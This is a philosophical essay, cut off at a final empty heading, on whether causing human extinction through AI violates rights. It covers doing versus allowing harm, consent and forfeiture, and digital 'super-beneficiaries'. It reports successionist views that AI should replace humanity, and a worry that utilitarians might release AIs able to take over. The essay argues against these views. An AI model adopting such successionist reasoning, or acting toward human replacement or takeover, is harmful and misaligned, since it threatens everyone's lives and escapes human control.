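# Human extinction caused by AI: the deontological objection and the distinction between doing and allowing harm

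## The question and the terms it needs

The deontological objection to human extinction caused by AI is that anyone who brought it about would wrong each person who died, whatever good came of it afterwards. Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Most deontologists believe that every person has a right not to be killed, and omnicide, the killing of all or almost all human beings, would violate that right for everyone killed. Many also believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Someone who accepts both beliefs may conclude that they must never build an AI that will kill everyone, but are free to leave one running if other people built it.

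In a hypothetical case, an official has authority over a large data centre where an AI is about to release a pathogen that will kill every human being. He did not build the system or order anyone to run it. He can cut its power with one instruction and would face at most an awkward week for doing so, but he does not give the instruction. He says that he would never kill anybody, but that he has no duty to prevent every death he could prevent.

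Neither half of this is obviously absurd. Most people accept something close to the second half in ordinary life. If a woman spends her bonus on a holiday when the money could have saved a stranger's life, hardly anyone thinks of her as a killer. The question is whether the same reasoning applies to the official.

Real officials will face probabilities, not certainties. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is his personal judgement, and risk raises difficulties of its own. It is still better to begin with a case where the outcome is certain, because the official cannot use doubt about what will happen as an excuse.

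### Deontology and its vocabulary

The main rival of deontology is consequentialism, a family of theories that judge an act only by how good its outcome is. The best-known is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing in them. A consequentialist who thinks extinction a terrible outcome can readily conclude that the official acted wrongly, because he could have prevented it with almost no sacrifice. On this view, it makes no difference that he only stood by.

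According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and their opponents almost universally disagree. If the consequentialists are right, there should be no objection to bombing innocent civilians whenever this would minimise the total number of deaths in a war. There should also be an outcry at the failure of richer people to save the millions of children who die of malnutrition, dehydration and measles. A consequentialist objects to omnicide only while he thinks the outcome would be bad, so he would drop his objection if persuaded that what comes after humanity would be good enough.

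Deontologists want an objection that does not depend on that calculation, so they need the idea of a constraint. A constraint is a moral bar on doing something to a person, which holds even when breaking it would prevent more acts of the same kind. The British philosopher Philippa Foot described a judge who can either frame and kill an innocent man or allow rioters to kill five innocent people. Foot thought the judge must not kill the man. This is stronger than thinking that killings are bad, because someone who thought only that would want as few killings as possible and would frame the man. Most people also accept constraints in smaller matters. For example, a commuter may not pick one stranger's pocket to buy off a thief who would otherwise pick five.

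Deontologists disagree about how firm constraints are. Some treat a few constraints as absolute. Others accept threshold deontology, the view that a constraint may be broken once enough is at stake. On this view, the judge might have to kill the man if the riot would otherwise destroy a city.

A constraint usually rests on a claim, which is what a person with a right has against others. If Ana lends Ben her bicycle until Friday, she has a claim against Ben that he return it on Friday. If he sells it, he wrongs Ana as well as making the world slightly worse, and she in particular can complain, demand it back or let him off. The claim not to be killed works the same way, except that each person has it against everyone else. So on this view omnicide is some eight billion wrongs, each with its own victim, rather than a single wrong done to humanity.

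People can sometimes act against a claim and still act well. Suppose a man whose daughter is bleeding badly takes his neighbour's car without asking and drives her to hospital. The neighbour had a claim that nobody take the car, and the father owes him an apology and a tank of petrol, but few would say that the father did wrong. Philosophers say that a person infringes a right by acting against it, and violates it by doing so without sufficient justification. The father only infringed his neighbour's right, whereas a joyrider who took the car would have violated it.

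The deontological objection to causing human extinction therefore has two parts. The first is that whoever kills everyone infringes everyone's right not to be killed, which is hard to deny. The second is that nothing could justify the infringement. This needs a further argument, and people who would accept extinction for the sake of a better universe will attack that argument.

The official relies on the difference between negative and positive rights. A negative right is a right not to be interfered with. A man asleep on a park bench has a negative right that passers-by leave his shoes alone, and they can all respect it at once by walking on. A positive right is a right to be helped. A toddler has a positive right to be fed by her parents, and a swimmer in trouble has a positive right to help from the lifeguard on duty. Positive rights are more demanding because someone has to spend time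 or money or take a risk to satisfy them, and that duty often falls on particular people rather than everyone. Philosophers disagree about how much help, if any, a stranger can claim as a right.

In these terms, the official's defence is that he has respected the negative rights of everyone on Earth and that no one has a positive right against him. The first claim might be true. The second looks doubtful even without a worked-out theory, because an official with authority over the data centre seems more like the lifeguard than like a passer-by.

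### The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing

To do harm is to bring a harm about, and to allow harm is to fail to prevent a harm that one could have prevented. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is the thesis that, other things being equal, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. (Where exactly the line between the two runs is itself in dispute.)

D is the weight of reason a person needs before he may do a certain harm, and A is the weight he needs before he may allow the same harm. According to the doctrine, D is greater than A. But to justify not giving the instruction, the official needs A to be zero, or at least no greater than his reason for not giving it. That doesn't follow from D being greater than A. If D is enormous, as it surely is when the harm is the death of everyone, A can be smaller than D and still be far larger than his wish to avoid an awkward week.

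The philosopher Warren Quinn understood the doctrine in this comparative way in his 1989 defence of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He held that doing harm and allowing harm conflict with different kinds of rights, and that the right against being harmed is much harder to override. He did not conclude that allowing harm without justification is a minor matter, and he used an example about the police to explain why. A householder has a right that the police not enter her home without permission, and a right that ordinary citizens not do so either. The right against the police is easier to override, because they can have good grounds for entering that a citizen lacks. Yet if the police break in with no justification, that is, if anything, morally worse than a citizen doing the same. Quinn thought that a person's blame for overriding a right without good reason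 depends much less on how easily the right can be overridden than on the person's motive and the harm they expect.

An unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing. Parents who let their children die by not feeding them are not thought any better of than if they had killed them. But most people think a woman may kill an attacker in self-defence. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore doesn't settle whether someone acted wrongly, though it does affect how good their reasons had to be.

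A defender of the official could drop the doctrine and claim instead that nobody ever has a duty to rescue strangers. That view is much less popular, and he would have to argue for it separately.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes two senses of "extinction". Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, and being extinct is the state that follows. Completely different processes can lead to the same state, an Earth with no people. An AI could kill everybody within a week, or everyone alive could freely decide not to have children, and the last human being would die of old age a century or so later.

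The right not to be killed applies only to the first history. In the second, nobody kills anyone, and it is hard to identify a person whose claims the childless generation has infringed, since the children they did not have never existed to hold any. One may still think the second history a tragedy because of everything later generations would have done and enjoyed, but that is an objection to extinction itself and has to rest on grounds other than the right not to be killed. In an intermediate case, an AI that secretly sterilised everyone would kill no one, but it would interfere with each person's body without permission, so people would have other claims against its makers.

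Someone can also welcome human extinction without accepting every way of bringing it about. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out, but he wants this to happen through people choosing not to have children, and he rejects killing as a means.

### The people involved

An AI catastrophe would have many human contributors, and the excuse of merely allowing harm may suit some of them better than others. Six roles cover most of the cases:

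- A builder designs or trains the system.
- A deployer puts the finished system to work, for instance by connecting it to the internet, to a laboratory or to weapons.
- A remover of a safeguard takes away something that would have stopped the system, such as a monitor, an access limit or a legal requirement to test. Philosophers call this enabling harm: removing a barrier that would have stopped a harmful process.
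- An official has public authority to restrict the system or shut it down.
- An employee works at the company and knows things or has access that outsiders lack, but does not make the final decisions.
- A member of the public has no office and no access, only a vote, a voice and some money.

One person can fill several of these roles. A chief executive may be both builder and deployer. An engineer who writes the training code is a builder as well as an employee, and an official who signs an order lifting a test requirement has removed a safeguard. The official in the opening case fills only one role, since he has authority over the system and has contributed nothing else to the danger.

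### People who accept extinction

AI successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity even if humanity then dies out. Some eminent people hold this view, so it is worth arguing against letting an AI kill everyone.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. When asked about AI causing human extinction, he said it would be OK if human beings really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers against utilitarian influence in AI companies, quotes this answer. Sutton did not say in that answer that humans are holding the universe back, but on another occasion he said that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist succession".

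Sutton explained his reasons further in an interview for an essay on people with such views. The essay, by David A. Price, ran in the Wall Street Journal, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts it. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who does the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Parents do not want an off switch for a disobedient child, but they would want some means of stopping a grown son who was about to poison a city. And the right not to be killed belongs to persons, so a deontologist can defend it without saying anything about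 DNA.

Others share Sutton's view. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the event. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. They did not necessarily agree with the idea. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke in favour of AI as a mere tool, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed with him. Those who disagreed with Carson also differed among themselves, and some hoped to merge with machines or to keep an enhanced humanity going. But a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Vox's reporter over drinks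 that it would be okay if humans did not survive at all, because human text has gone into training the AIs and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

It is hard to say how common such views are. AI Frontiers quotes estimates from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction on moral grounds, because they expect AI to be morally better than people and think the universe will improve "if we let it replace us entirely". About 5% would accept it because they think AI "will be more fit for survival than humans", and that humanity should embrace this and go extinct as almost all species eventually do. These figures are one researcher's guesses, not survey results. The two groups may also overlap, so their total could be less than 15%.

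The two reasons also need different replies. The first is a claim about value, and a deontologist has to explain why a better universe would not justify killing the people in this one. The second is mostly a prediction, and it gives little support to any conclusion about what people may do, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies does not excuse murder.

Sutton's remark about not resisting and Critch's phrase about letting AI replace us both describe standing by. The official talks the same way, though he does not claim to welcome the result. This is an odd way to talk for anyone whose job is building the AI that would replace us, since they would be helping to bring that about.

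## Why deontologists count killing everyone as a violation of rights

Deontologists can put their case against omnicide as an argument with four premises:

1. Every person has a claim not to be killed.
2. Anyone who commits omnicide infringes that claim once for each person who dies.
3. No standard exception applies. The victims have not consented or forfeited their claims through wrongdoing, and the killer is not defending anybody against them.
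4. No greater good overrides the claims.

It follows that omnicide violates the rights of everyone who dies in it. Successionists dispute the last premise, but one can defend the other three without settling how far benefits and numbers can outweigh a claim. The argument covers only a human killer who knows what he is doing. Whether an AI could itself violate a right is a separate question.

### The claim not to be killed

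The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat the humanity in a person as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to choose one's own ends by reasoning, not the species. A surgeon who kills a healthy visitor for his organs treats him merely as a means, because the visitor had no chance to accept or refuse that purpose.

An AI catastrophe might not use people in this way. The AI might instead remove them as obstacles. So a Kantian also needs the other half of the formula, which requires treating people as ends. Kant held that something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal worth, but that a person has dignity and therefore no equivalent. This bears on plans to replace humanity. On this view, a firm loses nothing that matters when it replaces an old van with a better one, but a woman's death is a loss even if someone happier takes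 her place.

Newborn babies cannot yet reason about their ends, which is a difficulty for the Kantian view. Kantians usually reply that babies have the capacity in an undeveloped form, but this does not satisfy everyone. Even if the reply fails, the claims of several billion older people are unaffected.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who called constraints "side constraints", based them on the separateness of persons. A person may accept a painful hour at the dentist to have healthy teeth in ten years, because the same person suffers and benefits. Nozick pointed out that a society consists only of different people, each with one life, with no larger being that gives up one of its parts and then enjoys the benefit. The person whom others sacrifice gets nothing in return. Sutton's thought that humans might be holding the universe back seems to require such a larger being, but the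 universe has no life of its own to go well or badly. If the AIs are the ones who benefit, the benefit still doesn't go to the people who died.

Critics reply that if killing one person would save five, the five are also separate people, each with only one life. I think the separateness of persons explains why the victim's loss remains uncompensated, but that Nozick needs a further argument to show that nobody may impose that loss.

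 Deontologists usually look for it in the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

Nozick also suggested that constraints might protect some kinds of being more strongly than others against harm for the greater good (Mogensen 2023, *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). A successionist could say that a sufficiently advanced AI would be to us as we are to mice. But if mice have weaker protection than people, the usual explanation is that a mouse cannot reflect on its life and shape it. People can, and they would keep that ability even if AI became more intelligent than they are.

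T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, developed a version of contractualism on which an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A principle might permit a person to kill everyone if he expects AIs to make better use of the planet. Under that principle, a thirty-year-old nurse in Lagos could lose perhaps forty years of life. A principle forbidding such killing would require the successionist to give up a project he cares about. Her objection is much stronger than his, so she can reasonably reject the principle that permits the killing. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, without adding them up, and counts only those that people can make on their own behalf, which excludes the objection that the universe would be better. Some critics argue that we cannot tell which rejections are reasonable unless we already know what rights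 people have. If they are correct, contractualism is a good way of organising our beliefs about killing but does not explain why those beliefs are true.

Few people get their belief in a claim not to be killed from reading Kant or Scanlon, and most would keep it even if theories like theirs all failed. A strict utilitarian will not accept the argument.

### Painless death

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus gave a reason to doubt the second premise. He argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and once it is present we no longer exist. Mogensen describes a weapon, imagined by the philosopher R. N. Smart in 1958, that would kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Smart used it against negative utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is worse the more suffering it contains. Everyone who lives on will suffer something, so that view implies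 the weapon would improve matters, which Smart took to discredit it. An Epicurean could say that the weapon harms nobody, and question whether anyone has grounds for complaint, without agreeing that it would improve matters.

Most philosophers think death harms people by depriving them of something. A student who dies in her sleep, for example, feels nothing but still loses the rest of her life. According to Mogensen, the most widely accepted view is that dying at a certain time harms someone to the extent that her life would have been better if she had not died then.

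This account has a well-known complication. Suppose a bus kills a young woman as she steps off the kerb. Had she not died that day, she might have walked home unhurt, or she might have spent three weeks in hospital with terrible injuries and then died. Her death looks like a huge loss compared with the first outcome and a small one compared with the second. Mogensen notes that someone could argue similarly that extinction was a small loss because something else would have killed us slightly later. For example, a company whose AI caused the extinction could claim that a rival's AI would soon have done the same.

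A deontologist can avoid the problem because the claim not to be killed does not depend on how much the victim loses. Someone who shoots a patient with three days to live has still murdered him. People can also infringe rights without doing any harm. If a stranger lets himself into an empty house, sleeps in the spare room and leaves everything as he found it, the owner has lost nothing, but the stranger had no right to be there. Quinn's view that a person has the right to decide what happens to her body fits this well. So even if Epicurus was right about harm, Smart's weapon could still infringe people's claims.

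### Consent, forfeiture and defence

A boxer consents to punches that would otherwise be assaults. Whether people can also consent to being killed is controversial, but suppose they can. Even then, only the person who holds a claim can waive it. In the earlier example, only Ana could let Ben keep her bicycle, even if all her neighbours voted to let him.

Suppose the whole world votes on whether to let an AI replace humanity, and 99% vote in favour. Those voters have waived their own claims, but they cannot waive the claims of the remaining 1%, about 80 million people. Many of the people affected would also be small children, who cannot consent.

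Majorities can bind minorities on many matters, and people who vote against a tax still have to pay it. But the state's authority to impose such decisions has limits, and no deontologist is likely to think it extends to killing peaceful citizens. Conscription is a harder case, because a state that drafts soldiers sends some of them to die against their will. Its defenders generally appeal to the need to protect the population, including the conscripts, and do not claim that voters consented on the soldiers' behalf. That defence cannot justify a plan for the whole population to die.

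People can forfeit a claim by their own wrongdoing, as an attacker does when his victim has to kill him to survive. Mogensen cites two philosophers who judged humanity harshly. Paul Taylor wrote in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!", and Todd May argued in 2018 that the torment people inflict on animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable. These points concern whether a world without humans would be better. They would support an argument from forfeiture only if each person had done something that made them liable to be killed. This is plainly false of a baby, and hard to believe of a subsistence farmer who keeps two goats. Even serious wrongdoers keep some protections. A farmer who mistreats his pigs may forfeit his claim to keep them, but he still has a claim not to be killed.

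Defence of others fails for similar reasons. If an AI had claims of its own and some engineers were about to wrongfully destroy it, someone might argue that using force against those engineers was permissible. That would not make it permissible to kill people on other continents who had never heard of the AI.

A builder might also plead that he never intended anyone to die. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, accepted that it can be permissible to cause a bad effect that one foresees but does not intend. On Riedener's reading of Aquinas, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), it matters whether the intended good is in proportion to the foreseen evil, and whether the good could be achieved without the harm. A lecturer who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting acts wrongly even though he does not intend to hit anyone. Riedener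 thinks that we could have most of the benefits of dangerous technologies while taking more care, so good intentions would not excuse a builder who took less care.

### Dying out by choice

Voluntary childlessness does not violate the right not to be killed. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people to choose not to have children and rejects any method of extinction that causes suffering or shortens lives.

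An AI might also cause extinction by persuading people not to have children. If it gave them good arguments and they made up their own minds, a deontologist would have no complaint on their behalf. If it lied to them or manipulated them, each of them could complain of being deceived or manipulated, but not of being killed. The last generation might have a hard time, with nobody young to look after them. Benatar thinks it is wrong to have children, but he accepts that the misery of the final generations might justify having a few more so that the population declines more gradually.

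Many people feel that the rights argument leaves something out if it permits humanity to die out by choice.

### Whether extinction adds a further wrong

Torres asks us to compare two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. In each, someone called Tom causes an identical catastrophe that kills 10 billion people, leaving a billion survivors in the larger world and none in the smaller one. On what Torres calls equivalence views, Tom does nothing extra wrong in the smaller world, because the badness or wrongness of extinction consists entirely in what happens to people while humanity is going extinct. On further-loss views, being extinct matters as well. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held such a view, thought that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills 100% is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills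 99%, because only killing everyone destroys the whole future. Torres mostly favours an equivalence view. The rights argument is compatible with either, since a further-loss theorist can accept all of it and add that something else is wrong too.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
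- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She asked which of these a contractualist can accept, and kept only the last two. Contractualism concerns what people can justify to one another, and only existing people bear the pain and trauma. The loss of civilisation does not count in itself. It might count indirectly, if the prospect makes living people miserable. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that knowing the end was near would drive many of us into despondency and detach us from much of what we value. But if everyone died suddenly and without warning, there would be no such trauma, and a contractualist could object only to the deaths themselves.

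Finneron-Burns leaves out the people who would never be born, because they are merely possible people. Most philosophers think such people have no claim to be created. A claim needs a holder, and if a couple decide against having a child, no child exists for them to have wronged. If they do have one, they have given the child what it supposedly had a claim to. So no one ever infringes an actual person's claim to be created. People who will exist are different. If a company buries leaking drums of poison that make a girl ill in eighty years' time, she will be able to complain about it.

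This reasoning also makes sense of how people think about having children. Most people see no duty to have a child just because it would be happy, but think it wrong to create one whose life would be nothing but agony. This is because the miserable child would exist and could complain, whereas a happy child who was never conceived could not.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, who both deny that preventing possible people from being born makes extinction wrong. They object to how both treat merely possible people, and argue that such people may have a claim to exist. If so, a couple who stop at two children would seem to wrong a third whom they could have made happy. Supporters could say that this claim is weak, and that the parents' say over their own lives easily defeats it. That seems better than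 condemning the parents, but a claim so easily defeated would also add little to the wrong of extinction unless we can add up the claims of trillions of possible people.

Mogensen shows that extinction need not be good even if the happiness of future people is no reason to create them and the misery of others is a reason not to. This answers an objection from the opposite direction, that on such a view humanity's continued existence seems to have only downsides. In the table below, each number shows how well a person's life goes, and a life below zero is not worth living.

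| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 only adds lives worth living to World 1. If such additions are neutral, World 1 is not better than World 2. World 3 contains the same people as World 2 and is plausibly better, since Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses two. If World 1 were better than World 3, it would also be better than World 2, which we have ruled out. So World 1 is not better than World 3, even though World 3 adds a miserable life as well as a happy one. One can give happy extra lives no positive weight without having to conclude that the world would be better if humanity died out.

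However, neutrality can cancel goods as well as evils. Suppose Afryea could live alone at level 5, or at level 6 alongside Beom-seok at level 1. On this view, the second option is not better, even though Afryea gains and adding Beom-seok is neutral. A world with both at 5 would be better than the second option, but by neutrality it is not better than Afryea alone at 5, so the second option cannot be either. Mogensen concludes that people who treat adding happy lives as neutral may have trouble showing that humanity's survival would be for the best, even if they value it for some other reason, such as art or science.

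### Duties to keep humanity going

A deontologist could instead hold that we have a duty to preserve humanity that we do not owe to possible people. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that human beings are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility, so morality would no longer have a place in the physical world if they disappeared. He concluded that everyone must act in ways that do not destroy the future possibility of such life. Unlike the right not to be killed, this imperative gives a reason against universal childlessness. But it may be less useful against successionists. If an AI could take moral responsibility, morality would still have a place in the world after we had gone, and Jonas's reason for preserving human beings would be weaker.

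Riedener draws three further arguments from Aquinas. He sets the killings aside, because they would be wrong simply as killings, and asks what else would be wrong with humanity causing its own extinction:

- Aquinas thought that God gives human beings a natural inclination to have children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we caused our own extinction we would fail in that duty collectively and for ever.
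- Aquinas regarded pride as the gravest of sins, and held that decisions over life and death belong to God. A species destroyed by a technology that it wrongly thought it could control would be guilty of pride on an enormous scale.
- Human beings are the only earthly creatures made in God's image, so the universe would lose the most valuable part of creation.

Riedener suggests that people who do not believe in God could accept versions of these arguments, since they might think that humanity ought to fulfil its potential and respect its limits, or that it has a special value. He also regards avoiding self-inflicted extinction as a perfect negative duty, so we cannot make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor, and the fact that it concerns the distant future does not weaken it. This fits the argument about pride, where the duty is to refrain from something, but it fits the first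 argument less well, because people can meet a duty to continue the species only if some of them have children.

He asks only what humanity collectively ought to do, not what any particular engineer or official owes. He also considers only cases in which we die out before a non-human intelligence supersedes us. He leaves open whether humanity would betray its purpose or fulfil it by turning into an AI, which is the question successionists care about most.

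People killed by an AI would have had the same claims however "humanity" is defined, but arguments for preserving humanity depend on the definition. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers use the term in many ways, with little agreement. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, humanity would survive if an AI killed every one of us and took our place, so arguments for preserving humanity might give no grounds for objecting to what the AI's builders did.

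### What the public thinks

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the difference between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction uniquely bad if they judged the step from 80% to 100% to be greater than the step from none to 80%.

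Each participant saw one of five versions. One was plain, one was about zebras, and in a third the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. The fourth added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fifth, survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and much happier future. Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

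| Participants | Plain | Zebras | Sterilisation | Long-term reminder | Happy future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not run | not run | not run | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | not run | not run | not run | 95% |

The general public responded similarly in both countries, except that in the American sample the difference between sterilisation and the plain version was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people attend mainly to the victims and neglect the long-term consequences, and suggest that more of them might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected carefully. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find it uniquely bad. But participants given the reminder were told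 which consideration to think about, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would conclude by reflecting on their own. None of the versions involved a killer, so the experiment measured how bad people find certain outcomes, not whom they think a killer wrongs.

A later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the public is concerned about more than the victims. It asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither, rather than repeating the comparison between 80% and 100%. In each of two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% called it bad, compared with 78% in a separate American survey by Schubert and colleagues. The reasons Americans supported most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect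 future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, they considered even a painless extinction bad, though less bad than a painful one.

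## Whether large benefits or large numbers can override those rights

A successionist can accept that killing everyone would infringe some eight billion claims and still deny that it would violate any of them, provided he has a good enough justification. He may offer the happiness of whoever comes after us. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described an argument of this kind in 1984 (quoted in Knutsson 2017). It purports to show that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. If the new people would be happier than us, a utilitarian seems to have a duty to kill and replace us.

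### Super-beneficiaries

AI strengthens the argument because it might supply replacements who are both happier and more numerous. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Nozick had imagined such a creature as an objection to utilitarianism and called it a utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could eventually build them, and they describe several ways in which digital minds might outdo us:

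- Software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as ours does over centuries.
- They could be cheap to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- They could think thousands of times faster than we do, and so live through thousands of years in one calendar year.
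- They could have better feelings. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures. An engineer would not have to copy that design.

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, which nobody has shown. But a deontologist shouldn't base her objection on the claim that the AIs replacing us would feel nothing, because somebody may one day build AIs that do feel. The argument for replacing humans is strongest if she grants that there would be trillions of these AIs, that each would have a better life than any human has ever had, and that they could exist only if we were dead. Many people who are not utilitarians will also find that argument somewhat persuasive, because they think a world full of good lives is better than an emptier one.

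According to Shulman and Bostrom, a simple form of utilitarianism implies that once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to give them everything and "let humanity perish" if we are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom instead suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that even 0.01% would be a fortune. They say the hard part is making sure that neither side later tramples the other.

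If such a compromise could last, killing everyone would gain the successionist only one ten-thousandth of the resources, which is a poor reason to kill eight billion people. Yet a strict utilitarian can't dismiss that gain, because one ten-thousandth of an astronomical amount of happiness may still be more than all the happiness humans have ever had.

### The world destruction argument

R. N. Smart used his example of a painless weapon to object that negative utilitarianism implies that someone who could kill everyone ought to do so. Knutsson calls this "the world destruction argument". Many people who use it prefer traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism is open to a similar objection, which he calls "Suboptimal Earth". Suppose someone can kill all of us and replace us with new beings, perhaps sentient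 machines, and that doing so would slightly increase total future wellbeing. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

One of the three main utilitarian replies is that the killing would not be so terrible. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö pictures a sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot, and asks why we would not make way for beings who could live far better than we do. Knutsson points out that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind, in which case his argument does not defend killing.

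Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. An attempt might fail and prevent a good future, or fill the universe with suffering. Knutsson finds it plausible that a traditional utilitarian should develop AI carefully and peacefully, but he thinks someone might eventually be confident enough of an AI's values that killing everyone would seem the best option on utilitarian grounds.

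Finally, some utilitarians say that people produce better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating consequences, so a good utilitarian would train herself to be incapable of mass murder. This is sensible advice, but the theory would still count killing everyone as right if that had the best results, even if no well-trained utilitarian could do it.

Knutsson is not neutral about which theory has worse implications, because he doubts that positive wellbeing exists. If he is right, no replacement could be happy enough to justify anything. But Suboptimal Earth does not depend on this view, since it applies only the utilitarian's own standard.

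### Hendrycks's criticism and the replies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the AI Frontiers guest commentary that quoted Sutton and Critch. He accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and achieving nearly the greatest possible wellbeing. For example, the public might vote to keep humans in charge of everything. Utilitarians who expected AIs to make better decisions might regard this as a disastrous "lock-in" and release AIs capable of taking over, even at some risk of extinction. Hendrycks says that the 0.01% compromise would leave humans living in a terrarium, and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs. He calls their influence an insider threat and wants the US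 government to eventually block it.

His evidence of that influence is mostly friendships, marriages and past ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These connections are weak evidence of how anyone would choose in a crisis. Government vetting of people's moral theories would also be alarming, since many people hold a theory without acting on its strangest implications.

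Effective altruists discussed the article in a forum thread, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One reply was that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no wellbeing or might suffer. Another was that an AI that escaped our control would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's happiness, so even people who want blissful AIs must first work out how to control them. Someone else doubted this, since an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed and also wipe us out. These replies give utilitarians good reasons to be cautious now, but leave open what a utilitarian should do once she is sure that the AIs are happy.

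The commenter who said that utilitarians can want humans to survive also complained that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because he dislikes its conclusion, just as slave owners would have disliked being told to free their slaves. Disliking a conclusion does not refute it. But freeing the slaves infringed no genuine claim of their owners, because nobody has a claim to own other people, while replacing humanity would infringe everyone's claim not to be killed. A deontologist can also be impartial. She can agree that a sentient, reasoning AI would have the same claim not to be killed as a human, and still deny that this permits anyone to kill people to create more beings with such claims.

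Hendrycks prefers his own theory, Eigenism, under which each of us should weigh others' wellbeing by how closely connected they are to us. An earlier essay, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, calculates from his illustrative figures that a person should count his own wellbeing about 360 billion times as heavily as a foreign stranger's. On that estimate, the wellbeing of eight billion foreign strangers would together count only about 2% as much as his own. The figures are rough, but a theory on which one man's life could matter more to him than almost everyone else's combined is a poor defence against omnicide. The right not to be killed protects strangers better because it doesn't depend on their connection to the killer.

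### Absolute constraints and thresholds

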